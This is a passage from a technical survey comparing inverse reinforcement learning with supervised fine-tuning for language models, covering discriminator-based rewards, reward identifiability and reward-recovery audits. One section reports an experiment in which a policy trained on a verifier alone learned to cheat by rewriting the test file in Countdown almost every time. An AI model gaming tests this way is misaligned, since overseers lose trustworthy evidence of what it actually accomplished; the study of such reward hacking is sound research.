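Demonstrations can also help when a verifier exists but doesn't check everything that matters. For example, a program can pass its tests and still be hard to read. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiply the verifier's score by a discriminator's estimate of the probability that the expert wrote the response. A wrong response receives a reward of 0, and a correct one receives between 0 and 1, depending on how closely it resembles the demonstrations.

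The discriminator compares the demonstrations only with policy responses that pass the verifier, so it isn't trained to recognise obvious failures. Damani and colleagues use its probability D directly in the reward. If they used log D − log(1 − D) instead, a correct response with D = 0.2 would get a reward of −1.4, which is lower than the 0 for a wrong response.

They argue that multiplication puts correctness first, which is true for a single response. But the average reward across responses is the share that are correct times the average D of those correct responses. A policy that is right 60% of the time with an average D of 0.5 gets an average reward of 0.30, while one that is right 80% of the time with an average D of 0.3 gets only 0.24. Training can therefore give up some correctness to increase resemblance.

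In the first experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model learned from 22,000 human corrections to faulty Python programs. Training on the combined reward raised its accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as training on the verifier alone. The model trained on the verifier alone tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions in its prompt not to. The combined reward led to small edits like those of the human programmers. Training with SFT or with the discriminator alone also led to small edits, but neither raised accuracy much.

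The second experiment used 25,000 stories from Reddit. No program can verify a story, so a language model compared each generated story with a human one, and a stronger model, GPT-5.5, judged the final results. The win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. Stories from a model trained without the discriminator won slightly more often, but over half of them had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories.

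The discriminator in this experiment received short summaries of each story's plot, style and tone. When it received the full stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down. Summaries keep the discriminator from using cues like length, but the developer has to decide in advance which qualities to include.

The last experiment used a version of Countdown in which the policy returns both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can cheat by changing the test. With the verifier alone, the policy soon cheated almost every time, and none of the KL penalties tested brought the cheating rate below 96%. With the discriminator, the rate was 1%, and the share of puzzles actually solved rose from 20% to about 60%.

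Multiplying the two signals can rank honest attempts above cheating when adding them would not. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 20% of the time and has D = 0.5, while a cheating response always passes and has D = 0.02. Adding the signals gives honest attempts 0.7 on average and cheating 1.02. Multiplying them gives honest attempts 0.10 on average and cheating 0.02.

About 10% of the demonstrations also contained cheating. In theory, an ideal discriminator would stop discouraging cheating once it was as rare in the policy's passing responses as in the demonstrations. The rate may have fallen further because the policy had almost stopped cheating, so it produced few cheating responses that could again be rewarded. Damani and colleagues do not claim that their method always prevents cheating. The discriminator would have encouraged it if most of the demonstrations had contained it.

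### When a critic can judge an answer it could not produce

If checking takes much less skill than solving, a critic can judge an answer it could not have found. This is clearest in Countdown, where finding an expression may take twenty attempts but checking one takes a few lines of arithmetic. In one example from Cai and colleagues, the 1.5B critic evaluates two expressions, gets 24 for one and 87 for the other, and chooses correctly.

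The critic also has to carry out the check. In the cheating experiment, the discriminator was a classifier that gave a score without writing out any reasoning. Used alone, it barely raised the share of puzzles solved, whereas RARO's reasoning critic raised it greatly on similar puzzles. The two experiments used different models and data, but RARO itself failed on DeepMath when its critic could not reason.

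Math problems often have no such shortcut. When the 7B critic had to choose between two values of an integral, it calculated the integral itself and picked the matching answer. A critic that works this way has little information that the policy lacks, especially when both are the same model. Seeing two candidates still helps if the critic can rule one out, such as a negative value for the integral of a positive function.

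Having the critic compare two answers by the policy tests whether it can recognise a good answer or only the expert's. Cai and colleagues ran a knockout tournament among 16 answers, which raised the 7B model's accuracy on DeepMath from 57.8% to 68.4%, so the critic can do more than identify the expert. But 15 matches with four votes each take 60 runs of the critic, and some of the gain may come from solving the problem so many more times.

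For poems, the tournament raised the 7B model's score only from 77.3 to 79.2 and left its win rate against expert poems at 25.0%. The critic's written reasons were sometimes incoherent. In one example, it criticised a poem for "non-explicit time markers" and praised another for a "static and inventive feeling". RARO's better poems suggest that the critic gave useful feedback during training, but they don't show that it could reliably pick the better of two poems by the trained policy.

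Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, found a similar gap with a much simpler discriminator. It used eight features of each response, including its length and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. When given a random expert response and a random model response, it scored the expert's higher 83% of the time for answers addressed to adults and 91% for answers addressed to children. When it chose the best of 16 responses by the same model, its choice beat a random one in only 54% of comparisons for adults and 63% for children, excluding ties. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 responses were too similar for selection to help much. Before training on a critic's verdicts, a developer can run the same kind of test on the policy's own answers to a few questions, using answers that people have graded.

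## Whether the learned reward adds anything to supervised fine-tuning

A reward that recognises good answers is worth training on only if it leads to a better policy than SFT on the same demonstrations. In theory it gives no such advantage. If the reward can be any function, the optimisation is exact and the demonstrations are unlimited, maximum-likelihood IRL and SFT end at the same policy:

1. SFT minimises KL(p_E || π) over all policies π, so it ends at π = p_E.
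2. IRL minimises KL(p_E || π_r) over all rewards r.
3. The reward r = β log(p_E/π_ref) gives π_r = p_E, so IRL ends there too.

The third line requires π_ref to give nonzero probability to everything the expert writes. The argument also holds for a finite dataset, except that both methods then reproduce the frequencies in the dataset instead of p_E.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out that training a reward model first can only lose information, because the reward model learns about the expert from the demonstrations alone and the policy's own samples add nothing new. They also prove that SPIN with a linear loss has the same average gradient as SFT. Any advantage of IRL must therefore come from conditions that the ideal case leaves out, such as a limit on the reward, a shortage of data or imperfect training.

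### One demonstration and a limited reward

In the example by Li and colleagues with one demonstration and three possible responses, IRL differs from SFT only because the rewards must lie between 0 and R. With R/β = 2, IRL gives the demonstrated response a probability of 78.7% and each of the others about 10.7%, whereas SFT would take the demonstrated response to 100%. (The table in the paper prints twice the correct value for the other two, which would bring the total above 100%.)

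SFT can also reach exactly the IRL policy, without learning a reward, if the developer stops training when the demonstrated response's probability reaches 78.7%. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number per response, and all three numbers start equal. Training treats the two undemonstrated responses alike, so the demonstrated response rises smoothly from 33.3% towards 100% while the other two share the rest equally.

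Whether the limit helps depends on the expert. If the expert gives the demonstrated response 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the limited policy nearly matches the expert. If the expert always gives the demonstrated response, SFT matches the expert, and 21% of the time the limited policy gives a response that the expert never would. We can't tell from one demonstration which case applies, so choosing R/β requires an assumption about the expert.

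### Do early mistakes compound?

A common argument for IRL is that it also trains the policy on text the policy generates itself, whereas SFT trains it only on the expert's text. Suppose a response has H tokens, and the policy picks a wrong next token with probability ε when the text so far comes from the expert. The chance of at least one mistake is at most Hε. After a mistake, the policy continues a text unlike any demonstration and may get every remaining token wrong, for a total of up to H wrong tokens. The expected number of wrong tokens is therefore at most H²ε. With ε = 0.01%, this bound is 1 token for a response of 100 tokens and 100 tokens for a response of 1,000.

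Ross and Bagnell proved this kind of bound in 2010 and found a three-state task where the loss does grow this fast. In 2011 Ross and others proposed DAgger as a remedy. The learner acts, and the expert provides the correct action in every situation the learner reaches. If the expert can always recover from one wrong action with little added loss, DAgger's bound grows only in proportion to H.

Li and colleagues cite the 2011 paper when they claim that IRL reduces this problem, but their method never collects expert feedback on the policy's text. Instead, it scores that text with a reward learned from the same demonstrations used for SFT. If the policy produces text unlike any demonstration, the reward model may be as unreliable as the policy.

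Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, also question whether SFT has the problem. Their argument is simplest for an expert who always writes the same response y to a prompt x. Until the policy first departs from y, it has written the same text as the expert, so its chance of departing at some point is 1 − π(y|x) whether the prefixes come from the expert or the policy. SFT lowers this chance by directly raising log π(y|x). If π(y|x) is 95%, the policy departs 5% of the time and loses at most 5% of the maximum reward R on average, whether the response has ten tokens or a thousand.

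The classical bound is still correct, but it holds ε fixed as responses get longer. Longer demonstrations also contain more tokens to learn from, and a language model uses the same parameters at every position. Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's average reward falls short of the expert's by at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| the number of policies that training chooses among. The length H does not appear. If every token can earn a separate point, R equals H and the shortfall grows in proportion to length instead of its square. They also construct tasks where no method can do better than this by more than a constant factor, even if it can consult the expert during training and knows the effect of every action.

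The formula describes how the error depends on length, but the bound is useless for estimating the error's size because a network with 7 billion 16-bit parameters can represent up to 2 to the power of 112 billion policies.

Real experts also vary their responses, which makes learning slower. The worst-case shortfall then shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. If every token can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed again grows with the square of the response length. Even consulting the expert does not remove this growth in general, so there is no reason to expect a reward learned from fixed demonstrations to remove it.

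The proofs assume that some setting of the policy's parameters reproduces the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues ensured this in their experiments by giving the imitator the same architecture as the expert. The imitator's shortfall did not grow as the task went from 50 to 500 steps for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. It did grow for a small language model that had to close long sequences of brackets in the correct order. They attribute this to the task, because the expert network's weights also grew with length, which suggests that longer sequences require a more complex policy. Nobody can guarantee that a model can match human writers exactly, and errors due to a mismatch can still accumulate over a long response. Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice for some problems, though not for the reason the classical bound suggests.

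Training on mistakes is also more useful when the policy can correct them. Swamy and colleagues doubt that a language model can do so unless it can backtrack. A model that reasons before answering can backtrack by abandoning a failed attempt and starting again. RARO's gains over SFT on puzzles are consistent with this, although SFT in that comparison taught the model to answer without reasoning.

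### Is judging easier to learn than writing?

Ng and Russell's original case for IRL was that a reward can be much simpler than the behaviour it produces. In a maze, for example, a reward only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to give the right direction in every cell. If the reward also takes fewer examples to learn, a developer could learn it from scarce data and then use reinforcement learning to find the behaviour.

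Swamy and colleagues tested this explanation with preference labels, where the same puzzle arises. They proved that if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, fitting a reward and then optimising it gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the labels. In practice, though, training through a reward model usually works better.

One set of experiments compared two ways of training a policy from preference labels, using summaries of online posts and Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. Every policy started with supervised fine-tuning on 117,000 summaries. One version then trained on about 93,000 preference labels with direct preference optimization (DPO). For the other, a reward model trained on the same labels ranked 25 of the policy's summaries for each prompt, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst of them. Both versions used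 the same hyperparameters and number of policy updates. With GPT-4o as the judge, the version with the reward model had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this margin hardly changed with fewer labels. A round of training with the reward model also improved a policy that had already trained on the same labels with DPO.

Further experiments tested other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used to train the policy hardly raised the win rate. The reward model still improved the DPO policy when all the labelled summaries came from the SFT model, so it did not need labels on a wide variety of text. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as larger ones, which suggests that judging summaries is relatively simple.

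Their preferred explanation is that training first finds a simple reward, so reinforcement learning only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. They prove that this produces the policy in that smaller set that best fits the labels, provided that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum and the set of rewards is suitable. The policy can be much harder to learn than the reward, even though the two contain the same information, because computing a policy from a reward requires accounting for every possible continuation at every token, while the reverse takes only a logarithm.

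If this is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues created two such cases:

- When the summaries had only two words, so that writing required almost no planning, the reward model raised the win rate over DPO by about 1 percentage point at most.
- When they scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words match a human reference summary in the same order, the reward model brought no improvement. Judging by this measure requires knowing the reference text for every prompt, and anyone who knows it can simply copy it.

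In the ROUGE-L case, a second pass of ordinary DPO still raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit. But neither case perfectly isolates the effect of complexity, because two-word summaries leave any method less room to improve, and a reward model may learn ROUGE-L badly.

The ROUGE-L result suggests that learning a reward from demonstrations may not improve on supervised fine-tuning. The exact reward, log(p_E/π_ref), includes all the expert's habits of wording, so it can be as complicated as the expert's policy. A reward model that learns to recognise the expert's phrasing is close to the ROUGE-L case and should add little. The explanation predicts a gain only if the reward model learns something simpler, such as whether a reply answers the question. Swamy and colleagues cite earlier results with demonstrations as support, but their own controlled tests all use preference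 labels.

They also argue that fitting a reward made of token probabilities, as DPO does, is as hard as learning to write. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* disputes this, proving that an implicit reward can learn to verify answers without the model learning to generate them. Suppose training raises the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to one in a million and leaves the probabilities of wrong answers unchanged. With β = 1, the correct answer's implicit reward rises by 6.9, enough to rank it clearly above the others, but the model will almost never write it. The paper confirms this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Models with implicit rewards learned to recognise these routes accurately but could not produce them. Explicit rewards may still work better, but the difficulty of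 writing does not by itself explain why.

A model's ability to judge also depends on its size. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to evaluate its own responses, with limited success. Training on the resulting reward did not improve the policy. The main experiments used a 32-billion-parameter judge for the same small policy. A developer with demonstrations but no larger model may therefore get less from a learned judge than the maze example suggests.

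*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) gives some evidence that training on judgements can work better than training on examples. Reinforcement learning with a 20-billion-parameter judge scored 84.20 on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, while SFT on responses from a 120-billion-parameter model scored 81.93. SFT also made the policy worse at mathematics. But the judge was an existing language model, not a reward learned from those responses, so it added knowledge that was not available in SFT.

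Some gains cannot be explained by the reward being simpler than the policy. Li, Vu and colleagues calculate their reward from two SFT checkpoints, so it is no simpler than the policy, yet training on it improved instruction following. Amplifying the changes that SFT had begun to make may have been enough to produce this improvement.

### Regularisation without a reward

IRL might also help simply by keeping the policy from overfitting a small dataset. The KL penalty keeps the policy near π_ref, and a reward network that can express only certain differences limits how the policy can move away from π_ref. Both are forms of regularisation, restrictions that sacrifice some fit to the training data for better results on new data. SFT can be regularised too, for example by stopping training early, and some of its methods also use the reference model.

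One simple method is to mix responses from π_ref into the demonstrations. If a fraction m of the training examples comes from π_ref, ideal SFT ends at

π(y|x) = (1 − m) p_E(y|x) + m π_ref(y|x)

In the three-response example, m = 32% gives the demonstrated response a probability of 78.7%, the same as IRL with R/β = 2. This version of SFT needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. But it is less selective, because every response, including the rude ones, keeps at least 32% of its original probability. A learned reward that detects rudeness can suppress rude replies while leaving other undemonstrated replies common.

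Earlier results suggest that regularisation explains part of the improvement. Inverse soft Q-learning beat SFT on translation with an added penalty and no samples from the policy, and DITTO worked much better when π_ref stayed fixed. But in the experiments with preference labels, regularisation did not explain all of it. Swamy and colleagues used the same regulariser with and without the reward model and still found a gap between the two, and they cite work in which adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO did not fully close the gap.

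Comparing IRL with unregularised SFT gives little evidence about the value of the learned reward. A developer should also try SFT with early stopping, mixed data and a KL penalty, each tuned on validation data.

### Prompts without demonstrations

SFT needs an expert response to every training prompt, but a reward model can score the policy's responses to any prompt. This is potentially a large advantage because users send far more requests than experts can answer. Suppose a reward model has learned from demonstrations of emails to professors to score polite responses 1 point higher than rude ones. The SFT policy is polite 60% of the time when writing letters to landlords, which the demonstrations do not cover. If the reward model still scores polite responses 1 point higher on these letters, training with β = 1 raises this to 80%.

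Training the policy on new prompts with the learned reward helps only if the reward generalises to those prompts better than the policy does. Suppose the demonstrations are emails to professors and the new prompts ask for emails to landlords. The extra training would be unnecessary if SFT had already taught the policy to be polite to landlords, and harmful if the reward model had learned that good replies begin with "Dear Professor". Adding more prompts also does not guarantee a gain, as Swamy and colleagues found when they nearly tripled the number.

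Most experiments on learning from demonstrations do not test whether a learned reward helps by training the policy on prompts without demonstrations, because they train on the policy's responses to the same prompts that the expert answered. SPIN, RFT and the method in *Beyond Imitation* all do this. A direct test would split the prompts in half and collect demonstrations for only one half. SFT would train on that half, while IRL would learn a reward from it and then train the policy on the other half. If IRL did better on a third set of prompts, the reward would have transferred something that SFT had not.

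### What a fair test holds equal

An experiment can isolate the value of the learned reward only if SFT and IRL get the same data, computation, starting model and judge, and the same access to samples from the model being trained.

Comparing IRL with SFT on equal data means giving both the same demonstrations and no additional human judgements. If labellers or a reward model selected the demonstrations from a larger set, as in the RFT experiment, both methods benefit from the selection, but the result no longer applies to ordinary demonstrations. Both methods should also have the same chance to be tuned. Fanconi and colleagues counted seven wins over SFT in nine settings, but they used the best of three versions of the reward in each setting. If each version had an independent 50% chance of beating SFT, the best of the three would win in nearly eight of nine settings on average. The versions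 are not independent, so the comparison is not quite this lenient, but the size of the gains is more informative than the number of wins.

Computation is harder to equalise than data, because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often stops improving long before it has used as much computation as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Giving SFT more passes through the data might only cause overfitting. It is better to use the remaining computation to try more SFT settings or train a larger model, and to also report results with only the data equalised. If the IRL policy uses its learned reward to choose among 16 answers, the SFT policy should also get 16 attempts, with the answer chosen by majority vote or by the probabilities the policy assigns.

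Training on the policy's own samples may help even if the reward has learned very little, so its effect needs a separate control. One option is to replace the learned reward with a fixed measure of similarity to the demonstration and keep the rest of the training unchanged. Energy-based fine-tuning with random feature weights was nearly a control of this kind. The gain from learning the reward is the full method's gain minus the control's.

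Training with the learned reward should start from the best SFT checkpoint, and the final model should be compared with that checkpoint. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues started from a model that had already finished SFT and expected further SFT to harm it, so beating a model given another pass of SFT would be weak evidence that the learned reward helps. Wiliński and colleagues report gains both with and without a previous SFT stage, but only the gains after SFT are relevant here.

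The judge should be independent of the expert and of the reward, and the test has to measure something that the demonstrations can teach. When Li and colleagues compared IRFT with SFT on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, SFT did not change the benchmark average, so that average is a poor way to compare the two methods.

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, meet several of these conditions, although their reward is programmed rather than learned. In their 1,877 synthetic tasks, a model diagnoses failed training runs and a program grades its answers with partial credit. In a pilot, SFT on 1,200 demonstrations raised the score on the hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while fifteen steps of reinforcement learning without SFT raised it only to 0.314. Before the full study, they revised their plan in writing to measure what reinforcement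 learning adds after SFT. Adding it produced only modest gains, on tasks that differed from the training data.

Most of the errors left after SFT appeared in every sampled response to a given prompt. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used, learns little when all the responses share the same mistake. Training with a learned reward would have the same problem, whereas a demonstration can show the policy an answer it never produces itself. If a program that grades correctly adds little after SFT, a learned approximation of it is unlikely to add more on the same tasks.

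The summarisation experiment by Swamy and colleagues could test IRL if the preference labels were replaced with pairs of one demonstration and one policy sample. If IRL's advantage over well-regularised SFT comes from the reward being simple, it should shrink as the number of demonstrations grows and nearly disappear for two-word summaries. If the advantage persists in both cases, it more likely comes from the additional computation or from training on the policy's own samples.

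## What the recovered reward means and how training exploits it

A reward can improve a policy without correctly describing what the expert wanted. Policy training depends only on the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt. A developer needs more than these differences to apply the reward to another model, reject bad answers with it or infer the expert's aims from it, and demonstrations often can't provide that additional information.

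### What demonstrations determine

Once a developer has chosen β and π_ref, unlimited demonstrations for a prompt determine the reward β log(p_E/π_ref) up to a constant, so they also determine the difference in reward between any two responses. That difference depends on the reference model as well as the expert. Suppose the expert answers the professor politely 65% of the time and β is 1. The table shows two combinations of reference model and reward that reproduce this behaviour.

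| Polite replies by the reference model | Reward of polite minus rude | Polite replies by the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +2.00 | 65% |
| 90% | −1.58 | 65% |

The reward favours politeness in one row and rudeness in the other, and collecting more demonstrations cannot determine which is correct. If the two rewards are swapped, the reference model that is polite 90% of the time rises to 98.5% with the reward of +2.00, and the model that is polite 20% of the time falls to 4.9% with the reward of −1.58. A developer makes this kind of swap by learning a reward with one model and reusing it on a newer one.

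The constant can be different for every prompt. If the best reply to the professor has a reward of 3 and the best answer to a tax question has a reward of 1, the tax answer isn't necessarily worse. A rule such as "reject every answer with a reward below 2" therefore has no basis in the demonstrations. A neural network will still produce numbers that look comparable across the two prompts, but their relative level depends on how the network happened to generalise.

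*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that an expert who always chooses the same action in a given state shows which action is best but not by how much, so even the differences in reward between actions become uncertain. Datasets with one response per prompt resemble this case.

### Dividing the reward among tokens

Cao and colleagues worked out which rewards are consistent with an expert's policy when every action has its own reward, assuming that the expert maximises reward plus entropy and that we know the policy exactly. For text, their formula for the reward of token a after prefix s has the same form as in inverse soft Q-learning, β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ v(s′), but v can be any function of the prefix. Each choice of v gives a different reward with the same optimal policy. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens,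 each prefix has 128,000 rewards to determine, but the next-token probabilities give only 127,999 independent values because they must add up to one. This leaves one number per prefix free.

In the earlier example, "I apologize" had a total reward of 2 and every other reply had 0. These totals can be divided among the tokens by giving "I" a reward of 0 and "apologize" 2, or by giving "I" 2, "apologize" 0 and "forgot" −2. The totals are the same either way, so with γ = 1 the policy is too. But someone inspecting the second set of token rewards would conclude that "I" is valuable and "apologize" is neutral. Treating the whole response as one action removes this ambiguity and leaves only the constant for each prompt undetermined.

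Cao and colleagues also show that a reward can be recovered up to a single constant by observing two agents that share the reward but have different discount factors or act in sufficiently different environments. An agent's choices depend on both immediate reward and the value of what comes later, and observing a second agent that weighs the future differently lets us separate the two. Text rarely offers such a contrast, because adding a token has the same effect for every writer and nobody knows a writer's discount factor. Their other method assumes that the reward stays the same over time and requires that every state be reachable after the same number of steps. Text doesn't meet this requirement, because a five-token prefix can occur only after five tokens.

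*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead selects one reward from the compatible set by a least-squares rule and proves how accurately finite data can recover it. The rule makes the estimate well defined but gives no reason to think the expert has the selected reward rather than another in the set.

### When the ambiguity matters

Whether missing information causes trouble depends on how the reward is used. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the rewards that fit a data source with the rewards that lead to the same result in an application. Ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result. This is true when training a policy on the original prompts with the original β and π_ref, but generally not when rejecting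 answers below a fixed score, rewarding single tokens or changing the reference model.

Preference labels can determine the reward more fully than demonstrations can, but only if people make the right comparisons. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between fragments of behaviour determine the reward of every possible step, given unlimited data and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. Comparisons between complete behaviours, including ones with different starting points, determine the total reward up to a single constant. Ordinary labels compare two complete answers to the same prompt, so they don't determine how the reward is divided among tokens or what the constant is for each prompt.

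The result depends on people making mistakes at the right rate. If a labeller chooses the better answer 73% of the time, we can infer that its reward is higher by 1, but if they always choose it, we can infer only that it is better. Similarly, we can infer how much worse an expert's second-best responses are only because the expert occasionally gives them.

New prompts are a more serious problem. Skalse and colleagues note that if a new situation consists mostly of states that were unreachable in the original one, the learned reward there depends mainly on the learning algorithm's tendencies. They prove a stronger result for rewards that depend on an action's outcome, where even a moderate change in how actions lead to outcomes can leave the reward essentially unconstrained. That result matters less for text, because adding a given token to a given text always has the same outcome. But a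 prompt unlike any in the dataset is a new state, so the first point still applies.

### Explaining, ranking and stating values

A researcher might claim that a recovered reward explains the demonstrations, ranks new responses well, or represents what the expert values. Each claim needs different evidence.

A flexible enough reward can fit any demonstrations, so it explains them only if it can also predict new ones, for example by telling new expert responses apart from the model's.

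To show that a reward ranks responses well, researchers have to compare its scores with independent judgements of several answers to the same prompt. The reward that Zeng and colleagues learned from UltraChat passed such a test for chat and reasoning but not for safety. A reward can pass without describing the expert's motives, because a surface feature such as correct spelling can be enough to identify the better answer.

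The claim about values is the hardest to support. Suppose a company requires its support staff to begin every reply with an apology. A reward learned from their replies will favour apologies, even if some of the staff find them pointless. Their replies reflect a rule, a habit and a preference, and a reward fitted to them doesn't separate these causes. Researchers can check the recovered reward against the truth only when they know what the expert was trained to do.

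### Recovering a known reward

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to make two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, less toxic. The reward came from a toxicity classifier. They then treated the tuned models as experts and tried to recover the reward from the models' output.

The recovered reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in a base model's hidden representation of the text. Training raised the scores of non-toxic text from the tuned model above those of toxic text from the model before tuning, and penalised pairs in the wrong order more heavily. On 500 test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered reward was right 84.15% of the time with the smaller model and 88.52% with the larger one. Both figures are slightly higher than the original reward's, though the paper's abstract gives "up to 85%" for the recovered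 reward.

The test was easier than recovering an unknown goal because the training examples were already selected by toxicity. Each round of training drew 50 toxic and 50 non-toxic sentences from a labelled pool of 1,500. For a model with an unknown goal, Joselowitz and colleagues suggest choosing prompts that capture the property of interest. An auditor could confirm a suspicion this way but would probably miss a goal nobody had suspected.

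The experiment also illustrates the ambiguity. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 passes through the data. Eight versions for the smaller model had similarly good F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, but differed widely in the rewards they gave toxic and non-toxic sentences. Some penalised toxicity heavily, while others gave high rewards to harmless text. Part of this difference doesn't affect the policy, because rewards of 0 and −5 have the same effect as rewards of 5 and 0. In a failed run, toxic and non-toxic sentences both had average rewards of more than 400, far higher than in the successful run, but the reward barely distinguished between them.

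Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as a strength because each version could correspond to a different human preference. But all the versions came from the same data at different points in training, so their differences are not evidence that people's preferences differ. A developer who chose the strictest version would be adding their own preference.

### Narrowing the set of rewards

The same research group later tried to measure and reduce the ambiguity. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates a probability distribution over the reward's weights instead of a single set. The method starts with a broad bell-shaped distribution and updates it in rounds by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to pairs of responses from the tuned and untuned models. A wide distribution means that many rewards still fit the data.

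If the plausible rewards disagree about a response, the auditor knows not to trust the response's score. Bou and colleagues use such disagreement to find unfamiliar prompts. They also add irrelevant keywords to prompts to test whether the reward relies on a shortcut. The keywords should raise the uncertainty of a sound reward, but they lower it if the reward relies on a shortcut.

They also present the narrowing of the distribution over successive rounds as evidence that the ambiguity is shrinking. But the log-likelihood in their model is concave in the weights, so each exact update reduces the variance of each weight or leaves it unchanged, whatever the data contain. Narrowing therefore shows only that data have accumulated, and the features could still be wrong or the pairs could fail to reflect the goal.

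Finally, Bou and colleagues train the original model on the average recovered reward and report that toxicity falls about as much as when they train it on the true reward. This supports using the recovered reward for that model, but any equivalent reward would pass the same test, including one that works only for that model. Training a different model on the recovered reward would be a stricter test of the claim about the underlying goal.

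Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, focus on pairs that the reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. An additional part of the reward model learns only from these pairs, under a stricter requirement that the preferred response score higher by at least a margin M. They report that the resulting rewards reduced toxicity more than those of standard IRL. They also prove that the stricter requirement narrows the set of acceptable rewards.

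The proof provides little evidence about which ranking is right. Suppose a reward gives the preferred response a lead of 0.1 and the margin is 1. Multiplying the reward by 10 satisfies the margin without changing the order of any two responses. For pairs already in the dataset, the margin therefore rules out only rewards that are too small in scale or produce exact ties. Limits on the size of the weights make the margin matter in practice, but then the result also depends on those limits. If a pair is difficult because the expert's response is poor, requiring a clear lead for that response makes the reward worse.

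### A reward with eight features

Another way to limit the ambiguity is to decide in advance what the reward may depend on. Wiliński and colleagues do this in Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations (PARED), the method behind the eight-feature discriminator described earlier. The features are:

- scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, which a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model assigns on a scale from 1 to 10
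- five proportions that show how much of the response belongs to each of five topics, which an algorithm derives from word frequencies
- the length in tokens, divided by 2,048

A logistic discriminator estimates the probability D that a response with these features came from the expert, and the reward is log D. The discriminator uses the eight features, their squares and their pairwise products, for 44 terms in total. With so few weights it cannot memorise thousands of demonstrations, and a developer can read the weights directly. But only three of the features have an obvious meaning, because the topics have no names.

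For the main experiments, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations for prompts from Anthropic's human comparisons. It was instructed to give adults ordinary helpful answers and children stricter, age-appropriate ones. Each audience had its own discriminator, but a single policy learned to answer both.

The earlier test of these discriminators used responses by GPT-OSS-20B. Their AUC, the probability that a random expert response scores higher than a random model response, was 0.833 for adults and 0.910 for children, but their best-of-16 choices won only 58.2% of comparisons overall, excluding ties. In a control where both sets of responses came from GPT-5.1, one with the audience instructions and one without, the AUC was 0.676, compared with 0.875 for the original task with the two audiences pooled. This suggests that much of the discriminators' success came from differences between the two models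 rather than from the effect of the instructions.

Wiliński and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the reward, refitting the discriminators throughout training. Gemini 2.5 Flash compared each trained policy with the original model on 400 new prompts per audience, with each pair of responses shown in both orders. The table gives the win rates, excluding ties.

| Training | From the original model | After SFT |
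|---|---|---|
| SFT on the demonstrations | 79.0% | – |
| DPO, with demonstrations preferred to model responses | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

Without SFT first, PARED did worse than SFT alone and no better than training on the two scores directly. After SFT, it had the highest win rate, although its 95% interval, from 83.0% to 88.2%, overlaps with DPO's. The comparison with SFT is also unequal, because PARED uses judgements from a 27-billion-parameter model that SFT doesn't use and trains for another 1,250 steps.

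Results in other settings varied:

| Setting | SFT | PARED without SFT | PARED after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 500 demonstrations | 57.9% | 64.6% | 65.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, same 4,000 demonstrations | 50.1% | 51.7% | 61.8% |
| Qwen, 4,000 demonstrations by DeepSeek-V3.2 on UltraFeedback prompts | 56.1% | 71.7% | 66.6% |

PARED beat SFT even without an SFT stage when demonstrations were few or came from DeepSeek. With Gemma, the gain after SFT came mostly from the answers for children, and training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores did much better, at 75.9%. Learning the feature weights from demonstrations was therefore a disadvantage with Gemma, though it helped with the other model.

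The gains after SFT don't seem to come from closer resemblance to the expert. In the main Qwen experiment, the discriminators could barely separate the SFT policy from GPT-5.1 at the start, with an AUC of 0.522. During training, the distance between the policy's features and GPT-5.1's, as measured by Wiliński and colleagues, rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236 while the policy's win rate improved. The policy's answers also became longer, which may have made the judge more likely to prefer them. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that style or length may explain part of the gain.

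All the demonstrations came from language models, so the results may not carry over to human writing. A single model judged the policies, and it comes from the same company as the model that scored helpfulness and harmlessness. The reported intervals account for the choice of test prompts but not for variation between training runs or judges.

### What happens when the reward stays fixed

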